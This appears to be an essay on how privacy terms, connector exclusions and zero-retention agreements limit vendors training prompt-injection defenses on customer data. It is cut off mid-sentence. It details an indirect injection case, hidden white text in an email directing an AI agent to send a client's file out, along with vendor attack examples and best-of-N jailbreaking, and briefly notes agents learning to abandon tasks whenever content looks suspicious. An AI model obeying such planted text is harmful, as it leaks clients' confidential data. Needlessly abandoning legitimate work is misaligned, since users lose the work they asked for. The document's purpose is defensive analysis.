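# Privacy and data-retention limits on training prompt injection defenses from customer traffic

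## Why injection defenses need examples, and who holds them

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to plant the text where the model will later read it, such as in a web page, calendar invitation or email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this form of the attack, indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed it working against Bing's chatbot. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions.

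The companies that supply these models could improve their defenses by collecting and training on the attacks their customers encounter. But those attacks arrive inside customers' correspondence and files, and contracts and data protection law limit what a vendor may do with such material. So do zero data retention agreements, under which the vendor does not store prompts or responses after processing a request, with stated exceptions. How much these limits weaken security depends on what training on examples adds to a defense and on who holds the examples.

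Injections do the most damage to agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mailbox search or a browser. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop an agent runs in. At each step, the model either reports back to the user or calls a tool. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the tool output, which the model reads before choosing its next step. A complex task can take dozens or hundreds of calls. Indirect injections arrive in tool outputs, since a mailbox search, for example, returns whatever strangers have sent to the mailbox.

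Refusing to continue is a poor response to prompt injection because the user has asked for something legitimate, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and the model can simply decline. The agent has to work through the contaminated material, ignore the planted instructions and finish the task.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as any passage in a tool output that directs the agent toward something its user did not ask for. An email asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a meeting contains an instruction, but it is not an injection because it addresses human readers.

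### Two defenses that learn from examples

An injection detector is a separate model or classifier that labels text as containing an injection or not. It usually screens each tool output before the agent sees it. When it finds an injection, the software drops the output, stops the task to ask a person, or passes the text to a slower and more careful model. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) points out that either the application developer or the model provider can run the detector. The provider has the harder job, because its detector must also handle enormous volumes of ordinary chat that almost never contain an attack. In either case, the detector learns from labeled examples of text with and without injections.

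The alternative is to train the agent's own model to ignore injected instructions. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. Before release, the developer builds simulations, each with a user's task, an attacker's task and tools that respond to the agent. An automated attacker writes candidate injections. Whenever one hijacks the agent, the developer saves the user's task, the attacker's task and the injected text as a triple. The developer then uses these triples to adjust the model's weights. With reinforcement learning, for example, the model earns a reward when it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

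Both defenses are in commercial use. Anthropic trains its Claude models on injections embedded in simulated web content and runs classifiers over untrusted material. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tests its injections on a simulated copy of the agent and revises them before settling on one. In one attack it found, a user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against attacks found this way.

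These methods have made models much harder to attack. The Decoder reported that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A later model, Mythos 5.1, is Anthropic's most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injections. Even a low success rate is still a risk when an agent reads strangers' mail all day and attackers revise their failed attempts.

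(A further family of defenses, which Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls system-level, keeps untrusted data away from the component that plans actions. It relies on the design of the system more than on examples of attacks, so limits on training data affect it less.)

### One email at a law firm

Suppose a lawyer asks her firm's AI agent to find and summarize the latest emails about a client's dispute. One of the emails it finds appears to come from an expert witness. Below the signature, white text on a white background instructs any AI assistant reading the mailbox to send the client's file to an outside address before continuing. If the injection works, the agent sends the file and then writes a competent summary, which is all the lawyer sees.

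Vendors use nearly the same story. In Anthropic's version, white text makes an agent forward every email containing the word "confidential", and in OpenAI's, an email gets tax documents sent to an attacker. Criminals have tried this too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Barracuda is an email security company, so it sits at a different point in the chain from a model vendor.

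By the time the agent has acted, six parties may hold some part of the attack.

| Holder | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The email, and certain knowledge that it is an attack | The lawyer's request; the agent's action, unless the file arrives |
| Mail provider | The email and the rest of the mailbox | The lawyer's request, and usually any sign that an agent read the email |
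| Law firm | The mailbox, the request, and knowledge of what the lawyer wanted | Often a step-by-step record of what the agent did |
| Agent maker | The request, tool outputs and actions, if it keeps logs | Knowledge of whether the lawyer wanted the file sent |
| Model vendor | The request, tool outputs and actions, while it processes them | The same knowledge, and possibly any right to keep what it received |
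| Cloud host | Stored files and passing traffic, or whole requests where it runs the model itself | Usually any permission to look |

One company can appear in several of these rows. When Google's Gemini searches a Gmail account, Google is the mail provider, the agent maker and the model vendor.

The model vendor's row follows from how agents work. A model chooses each action based on the operator's instructions, the user's task, its own earlier actions and the tool outputs they produced, so the agent's software has to send it all of this at every step. Once the planted email has entered the conversation, it is normally included in each later request along with the client's genuine correspondence, so the vendor briefly has almost the whole attack in one place.

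A useful training record has five parts: the injected text, the content around it, the user's task, the agent's action and a correct label. The label is the hardest to get. In a simulation, the developer knows where the injection is because they planted it. Liu could label tool outputs automatically by running the same tool calls in a clean environment and an attacked one, then marking every output that differed. In deployment, as He and colleagues note, the defender does not know whether an output is contaminated, where the injection is or what the attacker wants.

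The text alone does not always show whether an example should be labeled an injection. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as a mismatch between the instructions in a text and what the user requested. "Send the file to our Leeds office" may therefore be an attack in one mailbox and a partner's routine instruction in another. If the lawyer had told her agent to do whatever the partner asked for that morning, the agent should follow the partner's instruction. White lettering strongly suggests an attack, but an attacker can do without it. The lawyer is best placed to settle a doubtful case, but she may never learn about it.

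How many of the five parts a vendor needs depends on the defense. A simple detector can learn from the text and label alone. Training the agent's model also requires the task and the action, and reinforcement learning further requires a working mailbox where the model can make repeated attempts and improve. A log of the law firm's incident doesn't include a working mailbox, so the developer would have to build a replica, either by copying the firm's correspondence or by inventing a substitute.

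### Scanning, storing, reading and training

Holding the email briefly doesn't give the vendor the right to do anything else with it. Four separate permissions are involved, and they are often treated as one in marketing pages and arguments about privacy.

Scanning means software examines the request and produces a verdict or score while the vendor processes it. The vendor can discard the text immediately afterwards. Storing means the vendor keeps a copy after returning the answer, for whatever period and purpose the contract allows. Human reading means an employee or contractor opens that copy. Training means the vendor uses the text to change the weights of a model, which may be a small detector or the main model.

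A vendor may have permission to scan content without the other permissions. Anthropic tells users of its Chrome extension that it scans all untrusted content entering Claude's context, and on the same help page it recommends against using the extension on pages with regulated data. If a vendor only scans the law firm's email, it protects the client's file but keeps nothing to learn from later except, perhaps, a count of detections. A vendor can also promise not to train on customer data and still store it, or promise not to store it and still scan it.

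The permissions to store, read and train on customer text are also partly independent. A vendor can store text for months that no employee may open. An engineer may be allowed to read a conversation that a customer sent in with a complaint, but not to train on it. A vendor can also train on text that no person reads if another model labels it, though the labels are then only as good as that model.

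The missing permissions make it hard to label examples. If a vendor keeps only the detector's score for a flagged email, nobody can check later whether the alarm was right. That would matter little if most alarms were right.

### Why harmless text matters as much as attacks

They are not, and the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a detector screens 10 million tool outputs a day, 10 of them contain injections, and it catches 9. Suppose also that its false alarm rate is 0.1%, so that it labels one harmless text in a thousand as an injection. Nearly all of the 10 million outputs are harmless, which means about 10,000 false alarms a day. The share of alerts that are real is

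9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. Catching the tenth injection would hardly change this figure. Reducing false alarms changes it a great deal: at one per 100,000 harmless texts, the day brings about 100 false alarms and 8% of alerts are real. For real and false alerts to balance, the rate has to fall to roughly one in a million.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection systems, which watch computers for break-ins. He concluded that the limiting factor is their false alarm rate, which has to be on the order of one in 100,000. Jacob and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prompt injection.

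The rate of ten injections in 10 million outputs is an assumption, and nobody has published the true rate for business mailboxes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports injections on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion addresses on the public web, or about one in 100,000, which is ten times the rate assumed here. Even at that rate, with 90 of 100 daily injections caught, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

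The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. In the deployments Liu considers, a flagged output ends the task. He gives the example of an agent that has to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned the message "Password updated.", and a widely used detector scored it as certain to be an attack. A deployment that drops flagged outputs would have failed the task, though nothing malicious happened. The risk is greater in long tasks: at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and if errors are independent, an agent that reads 100 tool outputs in one task has nearly a one in ten chance of being stopped by a false alarm.

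Sending alerts to a second, larger model is gentler. According to Kale and Vishwanath, such a check takes on the order of a second per item. At one second each, 10,000 alerts a day would need less than three hours of computing. But harmless texts outnumber attacks by 1,100 to one among those alerts, so the second model needs a very low false alarm rate. That is hardest to achieve on these texts because they are the harmless ones that most resemble attacks.

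Injection detectors need hard negatives, which are harmless training examples that look like attacks. Detectors trained without them learn shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (2024) documents classifiers that had learned to label text malicious because it contained a trigger word such as "ignore". Zhang and colleagues found that without hard negatives, their detection models memorized vocabulary common in attacks. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched example to the training data: a "clean twin", which is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike", which is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. Adding both cut false alarms steeply.

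The law firm's mailbox is full of hard negatives, such as "Please forward the signed settlement to the other side today," "Ignore my previous email and use the attached draft," and "Do not mention this to the client until Friday." Lawyers routinely write such sentences, so a detector that flags them is useless to a law firm. The sentences are also confidential, and many will be privileged. The clean twin of the attack is the expert witness's email with the white text removed, in the same search results, and it is almost as sensitive as the original.

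Training the agent's own model requires harmless material for a related reason. If the reward depends only on how a whole run turned out, He and colleagues warn, an agent can learn to abandon the task whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops attacks but leaves the work undone.

BrowseSafe gives some idea of what customer traffic contributes in practice. It used a sample of 100,000 anonymized and redacted tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of users to derive realistic page structures and see how pages vary, then generated the attacks artificially. The customer traffic supplied ordinary web content, which is much easier to redact than a legal file.

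### The claim that deployment improves defenses

Vendors nonetheless put weight on real attacks. They argue that a vendor with many customers sees many attacks, retrains on them, and so improves its defenses. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* makes this argument most clearly. When the company opened the extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, it wrote that internal testing cannot replicate how people browse or how malicious content appears in practice, and that it would use what it learned from the pilot in both its injection classifiers and its models. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for their detector, which would pass doubtful cases to a slower reasoning model. The results would feed a "data flywheel" that helps catch new attacks as they appear.

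The premise about realism is plausible, but Anthropic asked for pilot testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups and advised them to avoid sites involving financial, legal or medical information. Those terms discouraged use in places like the law firm's mailbox. When Anthropic reported much lower attack success rates with Opus 4.5 that autumn, it described work on simulated training content, better classifiers and human attackers on its own staff, but did not say what the pilot had contributed.

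Google describes a cycle that can run without customer traffic. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources of new attacks: human testers, automated testers, outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, and public disclosures. Google expands these attacks into synthetic variants, retrains its detectors on them and uses them to harden Gemini. In 2025, Google said its classifiers drew on "real-world examples", but it said the underlying catalog came from work with researchers in its rewards program.

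More attacks don't automatically make better training material, either. A study by He and colleagues compared two automated attackers on the same small open model. During training, one succeeded in 69% of its attempts and the other in 33%. Against the strongest of three unseen attack methods, the model fell for 47.5% of attacks after training on the more successful attacker's output, and 27.5% after training on the other's. The researchers attribute the gap partly to repetition, since training on thousands of rewordings of one trick may fix only one weakness. Customer traffic could also be repetitive. Khodayari and Acharya found that a small number of recurring templates accounted for most injections on the web, so any value in collecting real attacks would come from the unfamiliar ones.

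Taken literally, the claim assumes that the vendor may scan, store and train on customer traffic, and very probably read it. A scan finds only the injections that the detector already recognizes. In the example above, it finds nine and misses the tenth, which is the one the vendor would learn the most from. To find that one among some 9.99 million unflagged outputs, the vendor has to keep them and search again with a better detector. The nine it does find are mixed with 10,000 harmless documents, so a reviewer would have to open about 1,100 private texts for each confirmed attack. A reasoning model could sort them instead, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the vendor would still have to store the sorted examples and would need the right to train on them.

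A weaker version of the claim is that training requires the attacker's technique but not the customer's text. OpenAI says it can emulate techniques it observes outside attackers using and add the imitations to its training loop. A person or model has to examine the original attack long enough to describe it, but the law firm's email never has to enter a training set. A description such as "white text below the signature, addressed to AI assistants, asks for a file" records the technique without revealing anything about the client. However, it also leaves out the firm's ordinary letters, which a detector needs if it is to avoid flagging them.

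## Which customer data the terms of service let vendors train on

Vendors sell access to the same models under two kinds of contract. Individuals accept consumer terms, under which Anthropic and OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out. Businesses and developers accept commercial terms, under which the vendor may train on customer data only if the customer agrees. A law firm's agent would normally run under commercial terms.

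Contracts such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bind both the vendor and the customer. Vendors also explain the same rules on help pages, where the wording is less formal and sometimes different, and a few of the differences matter for prompt injections. The Google and Microsoft rows below cover only business and developer services.

| Product | Training on content | Storage | Human reading and safety uses |
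|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out; feedback and safety flags override the opt-out | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years if training is on; flagged chats up to 2 years | Safety review of flagged chats, which may also train safety models |
| Claude for Work, Anthropic API | No, except through feedback or an opt-in program | API traffic 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years; feedback 5 years | Staff who need to know may see content; no stated right to train safety models on it |
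| ChatGPT for individuals | Yes, unless the user opts out | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI lists safety among the benefits of training on chats |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | Depends on product and settings | OpenAI may use content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse |
| Gemini in Google Workspace (2025 terms) | Not for generative models | Gemini app activity up to 18 months | No human review of chats |
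| Google Cloud's Vertex AI (2025 terms) | Not for foundation models | Prompts logged for abuse checks, up to 30 days | Staff may read logged prompts; Google trains no model on them |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Not on prompts that pass through automated abuse review | That review stores nothing | Staff may read some flagged prompts, unless Microsoft has approved an exemption |

### Anthropic's ban on training on business content

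Under its commercial contract, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services." The contract doesn't define "models", but an injection detector is a model, so on a plain reading Anthropic can't train either a detector or Claude itself on business traffic.

Anthropic's help page for business customers, *Is my data used for model training?*, describes the ban only as a default, with exceptions for feedback, bug reports and any other permission the customer gives. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement the contract, a customer can give such permission by switching on the Development Partner Program, which lets Anthropic use the data the customer submits, including to train models. A law firm could hardly do that with its clients' correspondence, so the program probably attracts organizations with less sensitive data.

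The contract defines inputs by who submits them, so the training ban can cover the planted email even though an attacker wrote it. When the firm's own software searches the mailbox and sends the results to the API, the firm has submitted the attacker's text along with everything else. The case is a little less clear when Claude calls a connector itself and the email comes back without anyone at the firm handling it. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which forms part of the contract, covers data submitted "by or for" the customer. That broader phrase makes it hard to argue that retrieved mail is unprotected, although the training ban itself uses the narrower definition.

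The terms support scanning customer data for injections much more clearly than training on it. The addendum permits processing for "verifying or maintaining the quality, security, and integrity of the Services", which easily covers screening tool outputs for injections. Anthropic may also keep data after a contract ends where it needs the data to combat harmful use. Neither passage mentions training. A shared collection of attacks drawn from many mailboxes would also combine different customers' personal data, which the addendum restricts except where data protection law allows it.

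According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. If its trust and safety classifiers flag a conversation as a violation of the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. During the first two years, Anthropic may therefore hold the full text of an attack that the contract forbids it to train on. For the last five, it may have the scores but not the text it would need to check whether the flag was correct.

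The contract also sets a separate confidentiality limit. It treats all customer content as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations. This limit affects even records that describe only an attacker's technique and name no client, because an analyst has to use confidential information to write them. Anthropic could argue that keeping the service secure is one of its obligations under the contract, but the wording doesn't settle whether it is.

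Information isn't confidential if it becomes public through no fault of Anthropic's, if another party lawfully supplies it, or if Anthropic develops it independently. These exclusions help with common attacks. A vendor that finds an injection template on a public web page can use that copy, even if customers have also received the same text by email. If an attack was written for one law firm and sent nowhere else, the vendor has no other copy to use. The restriction is therefore tightest on the unfamiliar, targeted attacks that a vendor would most like to see.

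Under the Anthropic supplement, the company has no access to inputs and outputs when business customers run Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The exception is certain designated models, whose traffic Anthropic reserves the right to keep and review. Only the customer or the cloud host can screen the rest.

Unlike Anthropic, the law firm has the right under the supplement to fine-tune a model on the firm's own data, which means training it further, as long as the result serves only the firm. If Anthropic offered fine-tuning for a suitable model, the firm could in principle collect the attacks in its own mailbox, label them with full knowledge of what its lawyers wanted, and train on them. But it would learn only from attacks on itself, and at the rates assumed earlier it might see very few.

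### Business terms at the other vendors

Under OpenAI's contract for businesses, the company may use customer content as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It may not use the content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same wording in July 2026.

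An injection detector falls under both sentences because it prevents abuse and a better detector also improves the service. OpenAI could argue that training one on business traffic is necessary to prevent abuse, but its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* supports the stricter reading. The page says that by default OpenAI doesn't train on any inputs or outputs from its business products. API customers can opt in, for example by giving feedback in OpenAI's testing interface.

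In its *App Security Whitepaper*, OpenAI promises not to train by default on data that apps (connectors and similar links to outside services) access in Enterprise workspaces. In the same sentence, it promises to monitor continuously for prompt injection. By default, then, any attacks it detects in that data do not become training examples.

Google's promises for business products often name the type of model they cover. Google's 2025 Workspace privacy page rules out using business customers' chats and uploaded files to train generative AI models. Google Cloud's *Data governance and generative AI* rules out training foundation models, the large general-purpose ones, on customer data from its agent-building product. A small injection detector is arguably neither, so these two promises alone wouldn't forbid training one on business mail. That doesn't mean Google does so, and business mail isn't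 among the sources of attacks it has listed.

Developers who pay nothing get weaker protection. Google's terms for the Gemini API, as summarized in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, let Google use content from unpaid services, but not paid ones, to improve its products and machine learning technology. A developer trying out a mail agent on the free tier might well supply usable injections, but these would mostly be tests on invented messages, because anyone handling real clients' mail has a strong reason to pay.

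### Feedback as a source of attacks

Text from an ordinary business account can enter Anthropic's training data only through feedback. When an employee presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train its models on it. The company first detaches the conversation from the user's and customer's account identifiers, but this doesn't remove the names of people discussed in the text.

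The contract is less explicit than the help page here. It allows Anthropic to use feedback "regarding the Services" without obligation but, unlike Anthropic's consumer contract, doesn't define feedback to include the conversation the customer is rating. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can avoid the question by turning off the rating buttons for everyone, and a firm worried about privileged documents has good reason to do so.

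For training against injections, feedback has an advantage over logs because it comes from the person best placed to label a doubtful example. This advantage depends on the user noticing something wrong. A lawyer who sees only a competent summary may not rate it, or may press thumbs-up, in which case Anthropic stores a successful attack with a positive rating.

People are much more likely to notice a false alarm than a successful theft. A lawyer whose agent refuses to process a routine email because it says "forward the signed settlement" has a reason to complain. Feedback should therefore contain more complaints about overcautious defenses than reports of theft. These complaints would be valuable because they point to hard negatives, the harmless messages that detectors mistake for attacks. But a developer can't turn a complaint into a training example without the email that set off the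 alarm, and Anthropic removes that email if it came through a connector.

### Consumer conversations

Under an earlier version of its consumer terms, Anthropic promised not to train on users' private material unless they gave feedback or the material was flagged for trust and safety review. The policy changed in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* announced a five-year retention period for users who allow training and kept the 30-day period for those who don't.

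Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether it can train on consumer data by default. The consumer contract permits training unless the user opts out, but Anthropic writes in its connector documentation that consumer training requires an explicit opt-in. Terms.Law, a site that compares vendors' terms, interprets the arrangement as an opt-out. For a user who never opens the settings page, the contract is the safer guide to what Anthropic may do.

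OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations to improve it unless they opt out, according to a March 2026 version of its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The company writes that this helps with safety as well as general ability, and it doesn't separate the two uses. A user who opts out therefore isn't offered the choice to contribute only attacks.

So both companies may train on a large number of conversations, including some in which an agent read hostile text. How much of that text they may use depends on how it entered the conversation.

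### What the connector exclusion removes

The consumer version of Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for connectors. When Anthropic trains on a user's conversations, it leaves out raw content from services such as Google Drive and from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. Anthropic applies the same rule to feedback from both consumers and businesses. The exclusion does not cover content that someone copies directly into the conversation.

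In the law firm example, the agent reaches the mailbox through a connector, so the expert witness's message and the white text beneath it are both raw connector content. If the lawyer discovers the theft and sends feedback, Anthropic would keep her request, Claude's summary and any comment she adds, but not the email. The record would therefore lack the injected text and its surroundings, which are two of the five parts of a useful training record. The record of the agent's action might also be incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't explain whether "raw content" covers only what a connector returns or also what Claude sends to it. At best, a developer would learn that a lawyer asked for a summary and the agent sent a file to a stranger, but not why.

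The exclusion also removes the firm's harmless mail, including the hard negatives that a detector needs. A developer could invent an injection to replace the missing one, but inventing realistic law firm correspondence is much more work.

Anthropic may still hold the email, since its connector documentation says that it logs the parameters and responses of tool calls. The exclusion limits training on that material, and Anthropic keeps the copy for the period set by its ordinary storage rules.

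OpenAI has a similar exclusion for Google services, with wider exceptions. According to its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, the company doesn't train its "generalized models" on data from connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive accounts, or on anything derived from that data, even when the user has left the training setting on. The exclusion doesn't apply if the user submits the conversation as feedback or pastes or uploads the data, or if ChatGPT repeats the data in its response. The same email can therefore be usable for training at one company and not at the other, even when both accounts are personal and have training switched on.

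| What happens to the email | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads it through a Gmail connector | Excluded | Excluded from generalized models |
| The user then sends feedback | Still excluded | May be used |
| The user pastes it into the chat | May be used | May be used |
| The model quotes it in its answer | Probably usable, as part of the answer | May be used |

The second row matters most for injections. A ChatGPT user who reports an attack can release the whole exchange, whereas a Claude user who reports one releases the exchange without the attack. But OpenAI also says that if a user has turned the training setting off, it won't use app data to improve its models, even when the data appears in a conversation. It doesn't explain which rule prevails if that user then sends feedback.

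Vendors can rarely recover a successful attack from text the agent quotes, because an agent under an attacker's control need not repeat the hidden instruction in its summary. If the lawyer pastes the email into the chat, the white text will usually come with it, but it becomes part of her own message, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Before training on the text, a developer would have to move it back into the results of a simulated mailbox search, or the example would teach the model to distrust its own user.

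Anthropic's consumer rules on training expressly include data that it collects through Claude for Chrome. If a user with training switched on opens her webmail in the browser and asks Claude to summarize it, the planted email reaches Claude as part of a web page. The exclusion for connectors doesn't cover it, even though the email and the mailbox are the same as before. This doesn't affect the law firm, because the rule applies to consumer accounts and the commercial ban also covers the browser.

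Anthropic's privacy policy is somewhat hard to reconcile with the exclusion. ConductAtlas compared the version that took effect on July 8, 2026 with its predecessor and found a new passage saying that content Claude retrieves from a connected service "becomes part of your Inputs." Elsewhere, the policy allows Anthropic to train on inputs unless the user opts out. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* called the revision the most substantive since September 2025 and noted that it applies only to consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as added detail about what the company receives when Claude uses connected apps, and doesn't announce any new training.

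The policy and the help page are consistent if the policy states the most Anthropic may do and the help page describes a narrower practice. On that reading, Anthropic could end the exclusion by rewriting the help page, so a consumer relying on the exclusion has a weaker promise than a business relying on the training clause in its contract.

### Whether the connected services' rules explain the exclusion

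Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ*, written for companies that list connectors in its directory, comes closest to giving a reason. Anthropic's terms with those companies don't grant it the right to train models on their data, though the FAQ doesn't state whether Anthropic ever wanted that right. The user's own consumer or commercial terms govern how Anthropic stores and uses whatever the connector returns.

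OpenAI did obtain that permission. Its terms for app developers give it a license to use and store what an app sends back, and leave other uses to its agreement with the user. That agreement may allow OpenAI to use the content to improve its services and keep them safe. Tech Brew (2026) told readers in January that ChatGPT can train on information from apps unless the user has turned the feature off. Excluding connector content from training is therefore not a general industry practice. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* adds that some apps and connected sources carry extra restrictions, and refers users to separate rules for Google.

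Google restricts outside developers who read Gmail or Drive through its APIs. Its Workspace developer policy limits approved uses to features that benefit the user, such as productivity tools and backups, and tightly limits transfers of user data and human access to it. A 2022 version of Google's broader API policy also required developers to update their privacy policy and get users' consent before using data in a way they hadn't originally disclosed. Under that rule, a vendor that had connected to mailboxes to answer questions couldn't start collecting attacks from them without first disclosing the new use and getting consent.

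Google's Limited Use rules bear most directly on training. Developers restate them in their own privacy notices, and the restatements differ in scope. Treasure AI, a software company, promises in its *Google API Data Policy* not to use Google user data to train, fine-tune or improve "generalized" AI or machine learning models. AI21 Labs, which develops language models, makes a broader commitment. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Workspace API Limited Use Commitment*, it won't use Workspace data to develop or train models beyond the individual user's personalized experience.

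Under Treasure AI's wording, a vendor could argue that a prompt injection detector isn't a generalized model because it does one narrow job. OpenAI's promise also uses the word "generalized", so OpenAI could make the same argument. The argument fails under AI21's wording, because using a detector trained on one user's mail to protect everybody goes beyond that user's experience. An exception that let employees read messages for security reasons wouldn't help the vendor either, unless it also covered training.

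These rules explain OpenAI's practice well. OpenAI accepts training on app data in general but excludes Google data, referring to "Google-specific data-use limitations." Anthropic's exclusion covers every connector, including Slack's and servers that users run on their own machines, so Google's policy can be at most part of the explanation. Anthropic hasn't given a reason, but it may have preferred a single rule to a different one for each service, or it may have wanted to reassure the companies that supply connectors.

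### Whether safety exceptions cover the victim of an injection

Several vendors reserve some right to store or use conversations that their safety systems flag. They wrote these exceptions for customers who misbehave, such as by asking for help with a weapon or repeatedly trying to jailbreak the model. In an indirect injection, however, the customer is the victim, and the attacker need not have an account with the vendor.

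Google's exception is the narrowest. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, the company may log a prompt when its classifiers detect suspicious activity that calls for investigating whether a customer has violated its policies, and it may use the log only for that investigation. Google keeps the log for up to 30 days and doesn't use it to train or fine-tune any AI or machine learning model, so it can't train an injection detector on a logged attack. Customers who pay by invoice are exempt from this logging, and others can apply for an exemption.

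Microsoft scores customers of Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models, on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the conduct seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. One hostile email among thousands of ordinary requests would barely affect it, but a firm under sustained attack might score higher. The system could then mistake the firm for the attacker, because the hostile text arrives in the firm's own requests. Microsoft normally gives customers a chance to explain before it suspends them.

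When a model reviews flagged prompts, Microsoft doesn't store them in its monitoring system or use them to train "the AI model or other systems", a phrase broad enough to include detectors. Authorized employees may read flagged content when the automated review isn't confident enough. Customers with highly confidential data, such as law firms, can apply to have this human review turned off, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

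Anthropic's exception for consumers is the most generous and the hardest to interpret. Even if a user has opted out, the consumer contract allows Anthropic to train on material flagged for safety review in order to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research." A hidden instruction to steal a client's file is harmful content by any ordinary standard, and research on injections is safety research. The contract also allows third-party content to become part of the user's material, and it lets both algorithms and people review content that may cause harm.

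The help pages suggest a narrower rule. Anthropic says there that it uses flagged conversations to improve how it detects violations of its usage policy and enforces the policy, including by training models for its Safeguards team, which does the enforcement. Its privacy policy for people who aren't users lists content "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" among its sources of training data. A conversation containing an injection fits that description only if the attacker's text counts as a violation by someone. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether an alarm from an injection detector counts as a safety flag. It could run the detector only to protect the user and never send the conversation for review.

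The wording also affects which models could be trained on the attack. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (December 2024) reported that Anthropic could use flagged prompts to improve its abuse detection systems but not the models themselves. The current consumer contract refers to "model training". This newer wording would let Anthropic make Claude itself more resistant, while the older rule, which remains in the reference to the Safeguards team, would let it improve only a separate detector.

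Anthropic excludes connector content from the data it uses for "improving our models", but it doesn't specify whether that phrase covers training a Safeguards classifier on flagged conversations. If it does, even a correctly flagged attack on a consumer's mailbox enters the training set without the email. If it doesn't, consumer accounts could supply complete examples of attacks that arrived by connector, but business accounts could not, because their contract has no exception for flagged content. Anthropic may keep a flagged attack on the law firm for two years, but it may not train on it without the firm's permission.

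## Zero data retention and the 2026 dispute over monitoring the strongest models

A vendor bound by a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement normally doesn't even keep a copy of an attack. In the law firm example, it would have almost nothing left to study once the agent finished its task.

### Who can get ZDR, and its exceptions

Anthropic approves ZDR one organization at a time and limits it to eligible APIs, products that run on a business customer's API key, and Claude Code (its programming agent) on Enterprise plans. A law firm that builds its own mail agent on the API can apply for ZDR. Claude's ordinary chat app for businesses isn't eligible, so a firm whose lawyers connect their mailboxes to it gets the standard storage periods.

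OpenAI makes a similar offer to "eligible API customers" in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). ChatGPT's consumer plans, free or paid, don't include it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions to zero data retention. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse and has people review them. This exception doesn't help with studying injections, which are usually text. Anthropic's exceptions are broader. It may store inputs and outputs when it needs them to comply with the law or to "combat misuse or harm". The theft of a client's file is a harm, so Anthropic could arguably store the email that caused it. The exception covers only storage, so the contract's ban on training would still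 apply.

Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR, so it may know that a request scored highly without having the text that would explain the score.

### What scanning one request at a time can miss

Scanning doesn't require storage, so it can continue under ZDR. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's real-time safety classifiers apply to all traffic, including ZDR traffic. Since each request from an agent normally includes the conversation so far, the classifier can process the lawyer's request, the planted email and the agent's earlier actions together.

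It can't compare that request with one from a different conversation, because the earlier text is gone. Anthropic's example of why this matters is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

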